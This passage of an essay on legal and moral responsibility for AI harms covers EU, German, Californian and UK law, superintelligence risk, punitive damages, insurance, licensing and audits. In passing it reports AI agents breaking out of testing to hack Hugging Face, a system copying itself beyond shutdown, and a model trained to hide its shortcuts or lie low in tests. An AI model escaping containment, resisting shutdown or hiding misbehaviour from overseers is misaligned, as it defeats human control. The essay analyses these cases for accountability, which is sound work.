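How much each member pays depends on how benefit and control are weighted. The reseller would pay €1 million if only benefit counted and nothing if only control counted. It would also be hard to estimate how much a newspaper benefits from one famous story. But the members could argue about this after the victim had her money.

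This rule puts the network view into law. The members can divide a fixed sum of compensation without deciding what percentage of the blame each of them bears, which fits Kiener's view that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be shared out. The rule also gives every member a reason to improve the network.

Enterprise liability might encourage companies to keep bad records. A company that used an algorithm as an assistant would have to pay for the algorithm's mistakes itself. But if its records were so poor that nobody could separate the algorithm's work from that of its staff, the case might fall under enterprise liability, and the algorithm's producer would have to pay first. Courts could prevent this by presuming that a company with inadequate records was using the algorithm as an assistant.

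### An industry fund pays for harm by many algorithms

Beckers and Teubner use the 2010 flash crash, a sudden collapse of the US stock market, as their example of harm by interconnected algorithms. US authorities pursued one trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed false orders to mislead other traders' algorithms. Beckers and Teubner accept that he triggered the crash, but attribute most of the damage to similarly programmed high-frequency trading algorithms, which reinforced one another's actions faster than any person could intervene.

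They propose an industry fund for such cases. Companies that make or use trading algorithms would pay a small fee based on their market share. The financial regulator would run the fund and could also order the companies best able to fix the problem to do so, for example by slowing their algorithms down. The proposal is modelled on the US Superfund, which deals with cleaning up pollution as well as paying for the cleanup. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, had already proposed a fund for harm caused by AI.

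A fund can compensate people even if no one is responsible for the harm. Its weakness, as with other shared insurance, is that a careful company pays the same fee as a reckless one of the same size. The regulator could reduce this problem by charging more to companies whose algorithms had caused trouble before, if it could identify them.

The conditions for payment pose a more serious difficulty. Beckers and Teubner do not want the fund to cover ordinary market losses, so they require that the interconnected algorithms have broken the law. But in the problem they describe, each algorithm acts correctly and the harm comes from the combination. If no algorithm broke a rule, the victims the fund was meant for might not qualify for payment. Regulators would need rules for the market as a whole that the algorithms could break together, such as a limit on how far prices may move in a minute.

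The agents that broke into Hugging Face also influenced one another, but OpenAI had launched them all for its own work. It would be odd to help OpenAI by making the rest of the industry pay for the damage. Beckers and Teubner reserve the fund for cases where no human's part can be identified, so their rule for assistants would fit the break-in better.

### European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People will be able to bring claims under it from 9 December 2026, but only over products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December. *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that second date forward by one day. People harmed by older products will have to rely on the older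 rules.

Under the directive, Ruth could sue the agent's developer without proving that the developer had been careless. She would have to show that the agent lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider how the product's ability to learn after its release affects its safety. The preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This almost directly answers Matthias's view that a machine's learning takes responsibility away from its maker.

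A court could also help Ruth prove her case by ordering the developer to disclose what it knew, and could presume a defect if the developer refused. If the technology's complexity still made proof excessively difficult, she might only need to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely.

The developer could still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. But an AGI might well do something no expert could have predicted, and this defence would then recreate the responsibility gap Matthias described.

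The directive otherwise puts into law the view that human responsibility is enough, and places most of it on companies that make and sell products. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but not for lost money. The directive would therefore not have helped Li even if he had lost his $20 million in 2027. The bank JPMorgan makes the client bear an AI agent's financial losses.

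Hugging Face could not have used the directive either. Only human beings can claim compensation under it, and it covers products on the market. The accident happened during testing, and most of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased model.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of what the first leaves out. It would have allowed courts to presume, in certain cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Victims who need to prove fault therefore depend on national law, and may struggle to show that a careless decision caused something an AI agent did months later.

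In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers development and testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a complete set of rules. But the AI Act mainly has regulators enforce duties and impose fines. It does not compensate injured people, which is the main purpose of liability law.

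### German courts and Google's summaries

German courts have had to decide whether a company is legally responsible for statements that none of its employees wrote. When someone searched Google for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam", Google's AI summary began with "Yes". It had confused the publisher with other companies. The publisher complained by email and then through Google's online form. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is an interim injunction and does not award damages.

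Under German law, a search engine normally has to act only after someone tells it about an obvious violation on a page it links to. The Munich court held that the summary was different because it was Google's own statement. Google's AI had arranged the material in its own words and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges were not persuaded by the argument that users could check the links, since people often read a self-contained answer without opening them.

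The court held Google liable partly because the publisher might otherwise have no one to sue. The linked websites had not made the false claims, so the publisher could not ask a court to stop them. Less obvious errors might also stay online if Google had to correct only *obvious* ones.

A judge may hold an engineer liable because the victim would otherwise have nobody to hold liable, since part of the law's purpose is to protect people. But an engineer does not deserve blame just because the victim would otherwise have nobody to blame. This difference is why the law can close some gaps in responsibility that philosophers cannot.

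Under the ruling, human control over a system is enough for liability, even when nobody foresaw the particular statement. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees several German courts moving in this direction and concludes that a company now "owns" what its generative system tells the public. That conclusion is premature, because a Berlin court decided on 1 June that an AI summary was not Google's own commercial communication, since users understand that it comes from other websites. As Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains, that case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other, but the judges saw the technology quite differently.

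Google told a news site in June that it planned to appeal the Munich decision, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). Vetrugno reports that a related case from Hamm may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle more of the question.

Meanwhile, the errors have continued. In August, a doctor learned that Google's AI Mode was attributing another professor's criminal conviction to him. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google told him it would not act. A court in Aachen then prohibited the false answers (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). To get this injunction, the doctor had to discover the errors, hire a lawyer and go to court.

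### California

A company might try to defend itself by arguing that its AI acted on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case in British Columbia, the airline's website chatbot had given a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the suggestion and ordered the airline to pay the passenger compensation.

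California has since passed AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under Californian law, OpenAI could not win merely by repeating that "no human directed" the agents' actions.

Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Ruth would still lose a negligence claim in California if the nursery and the developer had both been careful. The statute therefore reflects only part of the view that human responsibility is enough. It stops people from using a machine's independence alone as an excuse, but it does not make them pay when they had no control or knowledge.

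The largest test so far is the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

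The suit depends heavily on what OpenAI knew. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He does not claim that anyone predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. If a court accepts his argument, it will have accepted that fairly general foresight is enough, which would make it much harder for developers to plead ignorance of what their agents might do.

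No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. It also objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue, but it is a poor defence, because if every developer knew about the problem, OpenAI presumably did too.

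Bonta wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled, but the court orders and the surrender of profits seem likely to matter more.

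The case might also make OpenAI answer for its decisions. Bonta alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A court can demand documents and make executives testify under oath, so it is the kind of forum Johnson thinks accountability needs. Hugging Face and its customers may benefit more from what they learn through the suit than from any money they receive.

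Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June on a different theory, calling ChatGPT a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. California's claims concern how OpenAI behaved, while a defect claim concerns whether the product was safe enough, so a careful developer could defeat claims like California's and still lose a defect case.

### The United Kingdom

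Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer pays the victim directly. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The rule makes the insurer liable without deciding who was morally responsible, so an injured pedestrian does not have to work out whether the cause was a camera, a software update or the owner.

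For most other AI, British victims have to rely on negligence or the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The act implemented the European law that the new directive replaces, but Britain has left the EU and does not have to adopt the new directive. The act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether it covers software supplied only online.

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends changes to the law, has been reviewing product liability since 2025. In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), it warned that there might be no person or company liable for some harms caused by autonomous systems, but it proposed no reforms. The insurance rule for vehicles would be a good model for other AI that can injure people. It would work less well for a chatbot that loses someone's savings, because chatbots have no established system of compulsory insurance.

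### Losses that stay with the victim

Liability for the greenhouse accident depends heavily on the type of loss. Suppose the accident happens in an EU country in 2027 and involves an agent that its developer released that year.

| Loss | New EU directive | Beckers and Teubner's rule for assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's damaged lungs | The developer pays if the agent was defective | The nursery pays if the agent's choice was wrongful |
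| The beekeeper's bees | No claim, because he kept them only for business | The nursery pays if the agent's choice was wrongful |
| The florist's €6,000 | No claim, because the loss is purely financial | Doubtful, because the nursery may have owed her no duty to protect her sales |

The beekeeper and the florist could still sue for negligence under national law, but courts are often reluctant to compensate someone for purely financial losses if they had no contract with the defendant. They worry that if everyone who lost money because of a closed road could claim, a small accident could ruin a careful business. That worry is no less serious when an AI agent mixed the chemicals, so the florist may still have to bear her loss.

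The beekeeper has a much better complaint, because the nursery would have had to pay for his bees if one of its gardeners had carelessly killed them. Lawmakers could close this gap by making a business owe at least what it would have owed if a human employee had done the same thing. The beekeeper would then not have to prove a defect, and neither lawmakers nor courts would have to settle philosophical questions such as whether the agent had a mind.

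This rule would not help people whose losses come from thousands of agents working for different owners, since each agent might have done nothing that would be wrong if an employee did it. Those people would need something like Beckers and Teubner's fund. The rule also would not help people harmed by an agent whose owner is unknown, dead or bankrupt, or by a catastrophe that cost more than any developer could pay.

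## Who would be responsible for creating a superintelligence

If a superintelligence did more damage than anyone could pay for, it might also be impossible for anyone to stop. Its developers could then truthfully say that they had no control over it, but they would still have to explain why they built it.

A man drives to a pub, drinks eight pints, and hits a cyclist on the drive home. He is too drunk to brake in time, but nobody accepts that as an excuse, because he was sober when he ordered the first pint. As with the driver who had epilepsy, his responsibility for the crash *traces* back to a choice that he controlled and whose dangers he knew. Tracing requires such a choice, so he would not be to blame if a stranger had spiked his lemonade and he felt fine when he left.

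Suppose a company trains a system that its own researchers think they may not be able to control. Six weeks later the system copies itself to computers around the world, and nobody can shut it down. The executives have no control after that, but they did when they approved the training. They have less excuse than a drunk driver in one way, because his judgement was already poor when he picked up his keys, while they were sober and could have stopped after the first worrying test. But they have more excuse in another way, because millions of crashes have taught everyone what alcohol does to drivers, and nobody has experience of losing control of a superintelligence.

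### How much the developers would have to foresee

The philosopher Manuel Vargas explained the standard difficulty for tracing in 2005 with the story of Jeff, a teenager who notices that rude boys are popular with girls and deliberately becomes rude himself. Years later, as a manager, he lays off some employees in a needlessly cruel way that has become automatic for him. His cruelty most obviously traces back to the choice he made at 15, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that it was enough that Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, which it did.

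Fischer and Tognazzini seem right about Jeff, but foresight can be too general to make someone responsible. Every inventor can foresee that something might go wrong, and if that were enough, inventors would be responsible for almost anything. A reasonable test is whether a careful person with the same foresight would have known what to do differently. Someone who knows that a system may pursue goals nobody gave it, and may resist attempts to switch it off, knows enough to delay building it, even without knowing whether it would attack banks or power stations.

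Published warnings pass this test fairly easily. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its public share offering warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On 29 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could ensure the safety of more capable systems.

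The warning in Anthropic's prospectus does not prove that the company's executives expect a catastrophe, because companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly so that investors cannot sue them later. But the warning does make it very hard for the executives to claim that the possibility never occurred to them.

A developer that had read the warnings would not be excused just because it sincerely believed that its own safety methods would work. Some drunk drivers sincerely believe that they drive better after drinking, and that doesn't excuse them. Experts disagree much more about superintelligence than about alcohol, but their disagreement is a reason for caution. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would hold, the sensible response would be to keep traffic off it until they knew more. A developer with good evidence that its methods work could show that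 evidence to others.

Responsibility can be traced back only so far. A researcher who improved neural networks in the 1980s could hardly have foreseen the consequences in enough detail to act on them. People who continued after hearing the warnings bear more responsibility, especially those with the authority to stop. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, those executives are much more responsible than the employees who warned them.

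### Jonas and the ethics of imposing risk

Blaming people after a catastrophe is of little use if nobody survives it. Police stop drunk drivers who have not hit anyone, because exposing other people to so much danger is already wrong. Building a superintelligence could be wrong for the same reason, even if it turned out to be harmless.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people's duties grow with their technological power. He thought older moral theories dealt mainly with people who lived at the same time and fairly near one another, because nobody could do much to affect anyone else. Modern technology can affect the whole planet and people not yet born, so those who use it have duties to them as well. Jonas's model for these duties is a parent's duty to a newborn baby. The baby has made no agreement and can offer nothing in return,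 but its life depends on the parent.

Jonas also noticed that people's power to act had outgrown their ability to predict the results. Matthias treats unpredictability as a reason to excuse the makers of learning machines, but Jonas saw it as a reason for them to hold back. He argued for giving forecasts of disaster more weight than forecasts of great benefit, and he held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, however good the odds.

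That last rule is too strict if taken literally. A superintelligence might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, so building it and not building it could both carry some risk of extinction, and the rule would forbid both. It works better as a burden of proof. Anyone who wants to take such a risk should have to show that waiting would be more dangerous.

Consent is a separate problem. Ordinary life would stop if people needed permission from everyone they put at risk, since even careful drivers slightly endanger every pedestrian they pass. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, because almost everyone relies on vehicles and drivers must by law carry insurance for the people they hit. A farmer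 in Malawi has no such arrangement with an AI company in San Francisco. She might benefit from the company's superintelligence, but she has no say in how much danger the company creates, and nobody could compensate her if the superintelligence killed her.

Nobody could get individual consent from eight billion people, so any workable kind of consent has to be collective. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complains in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent". In October 2025 it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

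The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Campaigns choose their own poll questions, so the 64% figure deserves some caution. But if the public really consented to the status quo, only a very slanted question would have reduced support for it to 5%.

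### Four excuses

Developers often say that someone else would build a superintelligence anyway. A careful company can make a respectable version of this argument. Suppose its system would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe and a reckless rival's 20%. If the world will get exactly one superintelligence, everyone is safer if the careful company builds it.

But this works only if the careful company *replaces* the rival. If both build their systems and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28%, and the careful company has increased the risk by joining in. In 1973 Bernard Williams described a similar case, in which a chemist named George is offered a job developing chemical weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job. The best reason for George to accept is that he would slow the research down, whereas a company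 that builds as fast as it can to stay ahead of its rivals speeds development up.

Every company can also use this excuse at once. If six companies each continue only because the other five do, each helps make the others' excuse true. A company that really meant it would want a rule that bound all six, and would say publicly that it would stop if the others did. Basu describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. That gives Anthropic a better claim to the excuse than a rival that opposed every limit. Even so, the excuse shows at most that the company left the world no worse off, and the company would still have built the system.

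Individual employees can say that their own contributions are tiny. An engineer might spend a year repairing a data pipeline at a company with 3,000 staff. If she resigned, the project might be delayed by two days. It seems absurd to call her responsible if the superintelligence the company built then destroyed the world.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known reply. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that very slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony, and each of them acts wrongly. Very small probabilities also matter when the stakes are this high. If the engineer's work made human extinction more likely by one in a billion, that would be equivalent, on average, to eight deaths. She might reasonably answer that she had no idea whether her work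 raised the risk or lowered it. This is a better excuse than saying her contribution was small, but a chief scientist who chose the design couldn't use it.

A third excuse is that the state allowed it. A builder who follows the building code does not usually deserve blame if the code turns out to be too lax, and private companies should not decide how much danger a whole society accepts. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also holds that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

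However, a government's permission excuses a developer only if the government understood the risk and was able to refuse. The committee found that the UK has no legal framework for the safety of the most advanced AI and no power to halt its deployment. In the United States, President Trump has said that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that has been told to police itself cannot cite the government's approval as an excuse. One government also cannot accept a risk on behalf of everyone else, and about 96% of people live outside the United States.

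The remaining excuse is that the expected benefits justify the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, but building it now carries a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. That risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A delay that removed the danger would save lives on balance only if it lasted less than about 2.7 years. This is a serious argument, and people who dismiss it as greed overlook this calculation.

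The argument also depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk is 10%, which is no higher than some AI researchers' forecasts, a delay of up to 26 years would be worthwhile. The case for waiting is even stronger if we count the future generations who would never be born. A good average outcome also does not replace consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably help. AI developers also stand to gain far more money from success than a surgeon usually does. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

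### Developers, investors, governments and the public

If one person's responsibility does not reduce another's, many people could each be fully responsible for creating a superintelligence, though they would differ greatly in how much they controlled and knew.

The executives and directors who approved the system would be the most responsible, along with the senior researchers who advised them. A large investor with a seat on the board would be nearly as responsible. Someone who read Anthropic's prospectus and bought a hundred shares would know about the danger but have almost no influence over it, and a teacher whose pension fund bought the shares might have neither knowledge nor influence.

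Governments would be responsible mainly for failing to act, and that failure becomes harder to excuse as warnings accumulate. A prime minister who has been warned by letter that nobody knows how to make AI reliably obedient cannot later claim ignorance of the problem. A small country without AI companies has much less power to prevent a disaster than the United States or China, so it has less responsibility.

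The public bears the least responsibility. Voters could demand stricter rules, and customers pay for the systems that companies use to build better ones. But most people can't realistically judge the risk that developers impose on them. Saying that "we are all responsible" would be unfair to them and would help executives avoid blame.

If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to hold a trial or an inquiry. Those who believe that responsibility depends on people's capacities can say that the developers would still have been responsible. This is harder to say for those who think responsibility consists in a social practice, because the practice would have ended. Even on the second view, people can hold developers responsible beforehand for the risk they are taking. This may be the only time when doing so helps, since having to explain themselves now can still change what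 developers do.

If people survived but lost power to a superintelligence, they might know who had built it but be unable to hold the builders accountable. Someone would still deserve the blame, so this would not be a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense.

### Why ordinary damages would not deter a catastrophe

Liability usually discourages people from taking bad risks because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. It stops working when the harm would cost far more than everything they own.

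Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to make $2 billion in profit from releasing a new system, but the release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) is $10 billion, so society would be better off without the release. But a court cannot take more than the company has, so the company's expected liability is only $50 million ($500 billion divided by 10,000). If the catastrophe would also destroy the courts, the company's expected liability is zero.

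In the worst cases the executives would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But each of them is weighing only their own life against a good chance of wealth and fame. Mountaineers accept dangers like that for much less money, but they don't endanger the rest of humanity by doing so.

### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil points out that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could be compensated. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss) in smaller cases that reveal a related danger.

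Suppose the system in the example also has a 5% chance of a smaller accident. It breaks out of a test and disables a hospital group's computers for two days, which costs the hospitals $20 million. A court would order the company to pay the $20 million. It would then add punitive damages for the much worse thing that the same kind of failure could have caused. To make the company bear the whole expected harm of the catastrophe, the punitive damages would have to be:

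$10 billion ÷ 0.05 = $200 billion

Before the release, the company would therefore expect to pay 5% of $200 billion, which is the missing $10 billion. This would give it a strong reason not to release the system for a profit of $2 billion. It would also have a reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution that halved both risks, because that would reduce its expected payments by $5 billion.

An obvious way to cheat is to prevent the small accidents without preventing the large one. A company might train its system never to do anything detectable in a test, which could simply teach it to wait. Google's training mishap, in which a penalty made a model much less likely to mention its shortcuts, shows that this worry is realistic. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could encourage companies to eliminate such warning signs. His answer is to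 give heavy weight to elasticity, which measures how far the risk of catastrophe falls when a developer makes the smaller accident less likely. A simple formula that gives the company the right incentive is:

punitive damages = elasticity × expected harm of the catastrophe ÷ probability of the smaller accident

If a precaution that makes the hospital accident 10% less likely also makes the catastrophe 10% less likely, the elasticity is 1 and the punitive damages are $200 billion. If it makes the catastrophe only 1% less likely, the elasticity is 0.1 and the punitive damages are $20 billion. When a chatbot gives someone the wrong refund policy, the elasticity is roughly zero, so its developer would pay no punitive damages. The elasticity for the break-in at Hugging Face would probably be high, because better methods of keeping those agents inside their test would also help to contain more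 dangerous ones.

The proposal does not depend on developers believing in the catastrophe, because an executive who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense would still have to worry about a $200 billion judgment after an accident that plainly could happen.

The proposal requires courts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If a jury thought the chance was one in a million, the punitive damages in the hospital case would be $2 billion. If it thought the chance was one in a hundred, they would be $20 trillion, which no company could pay. So the proposal works best for fairly small risks and fails at the levels that worry many researchers, because bankruptcy again limits what the company can lose.

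Existing US law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards should be ten or more times the victim's compensation. If the hospitals' compensation were $20 million, punitive damages would usually have to be less than $200 million, a thousandth of what the formula requires. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his remedies are controversial, though he says most critics doubt either the catastrophic risk or the politics. He also wants strict liability, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares building the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite.

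The company did impose the risk, and courts already fine people for dangerous driving when nobody is hurt, which weakens any complaint that the company is being punished for something that never happened. Timing is a bigger problem, because large lawsuits take years and some forecasters expect superintelligence sooner than that. The first serious accident might also be the catastrophe itself, in which case there would be no smaller case to bring beforehand.

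### Insurance, licences, audits and a ban

The alternatives to punitive damages mostly act earlier, and each gives the job of judging the risk to somebody different.

| Measure | Who judges the risk | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | Courts | After a smaller accident, though fear of them may work sooner | The first serious accident may be the catastrophe |
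| Compulsory insurance | Insurers | Before a company trains or releases a system | Nobody can insure the largest losses |
| Licensing | A regulator | Before a company trains or releases a system | The regulator may know less than the developer |
| Audits | Auditors | While the company is working | Auditors may be unable to stop anything |
| Prohibition | Lawmakers | Before development begins | Projects may continue in secret or abroad |

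The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal to combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. In its example, an insurer would want at least $10 billion to cover the punitive damages, and would charge less if the company could show that its system was safer. Insurers would therefore have a reason to inspect systems closely. No insurer could cover damages of $20 trillion, so a legal requirement for that much cover would amount to a ban.

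American law requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, but it also caps their liability for an accident. If AI companies had a similar cap, the public would bear any losses above it.

Licensing does not depend on anyone's ability to pay, because a regulator could refuse permission until the developer had shown that its system was safe enough, as happens with new medicines. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments regulate properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because he thinks liability deals more directly with the central problem, that companies create risks for other people. He has a good case when the danger is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a company can reduce by spending money, but if the chance is closer to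 1 in 100, somebody needs the power to refuse permission in advance.

A licence for releasing a system would come too late in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an unreleased model. The British MPs therefore also want controls on training and on companies' internal use of AI, and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. They note that a company cooperating voluntarily may not act when the government's safety assessment differs from its own.

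The United States has so far chosen voluntary audits. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino explains that, under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

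In early December, the companies agreed to some deadlines. By 31 December, each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

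David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. They did so in the sense of taking on a role and some tasks. But the auditors will report to the company's own board, and nobody outside the company can demand an answer or impose a penalty under the accord. The accord may be most useful in making it harder for executives to claim later that they didn't know about a danger. If an auditor warned a board that its containment was poor and the system escaped three months later, it would be easy to trace the disaster to the board.

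In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". Under its four principles, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. The principles on openness and independent checks would make it harder for developers to claim they didn't know the risks. The compact is still only a proposal, and without a power to halt development it would leave the hardest decision, whether to stop, to the companies. But an international agreement is the right way to address the excuse that someone else would build superintelligence anyway, because most of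 the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* go much further and call for a prohibition on developing it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, considers a prohibition morally clear but expects practical problems, since developers might move abroad or work in secret and lawmakers would struggle to define the systems they were banning. He also notes that bans on human cloning and on biological and chemical weapons show that such limits are possible. Superintelligence is probably harder to ban than cloning because the financial rewards are much larger. However, training the most advanced systems currently takes enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide.

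The ban in the statement is conditional, so in practice it would resemble a licensing requirement that no company could yet meet. Compulsory insurance would have a similar effect if insurers thought the risk was high. The proposals differ most over who decides when the danger is small enough. Because the risk is to everyone alive, that decision should not belong to a jury in one country or to an insurer, and least of all to the company that wants to proceed. A regulator acting under an international agreement would have a better claim to make it, but no such regulator exists.

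## Whether AI should be a legal person, and whether law could bind a superintelligence

Until such a regulator exists, people harmed by AI will depend mainly on ordinary courts, and a court needs somebody to hold liable. Suppose a man in Lisbon sets up an AI agent called Magpie to trade concert tickets, then dies without anyone else knowing it exists. Magpie carries on trading and paying for its own servers. Three years later, 400 people pay it €300 each for tickets to a concert that nobody has organised, and its account holds €90,000. The man's heirs divided his estate long ago, so the buyers have no obvious person to sue, but they could sue Magpie if the law treated it as a person.

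### A bundle of rights and duties

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. A company is one, so an unpaid supplier can sue the company instead of its shareholders. Joffrey Baeyaert's *Beyond Personhood* (2025) traces the idea from Roman law to modern companies, trusts and environmental entities. It argues that lawmakers have granted personhood to solve problems of government, not to recognise moral agents.

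Legal persons do not all have the same rights and duties. A company can own a factory and must pay tax, but it cannot marry. A child can inherit a house but can usually back out of a contract. A forum post, *Legal Personhood for Models*, compares these sets of rights and duties to partly overlapping circles, with no kind of legal person simply "more" of a person than another. Lawmakers could therefore let Magpie own the €90,000 and let the buyers sue it for the money, without giving it the right to free speech or a vote.

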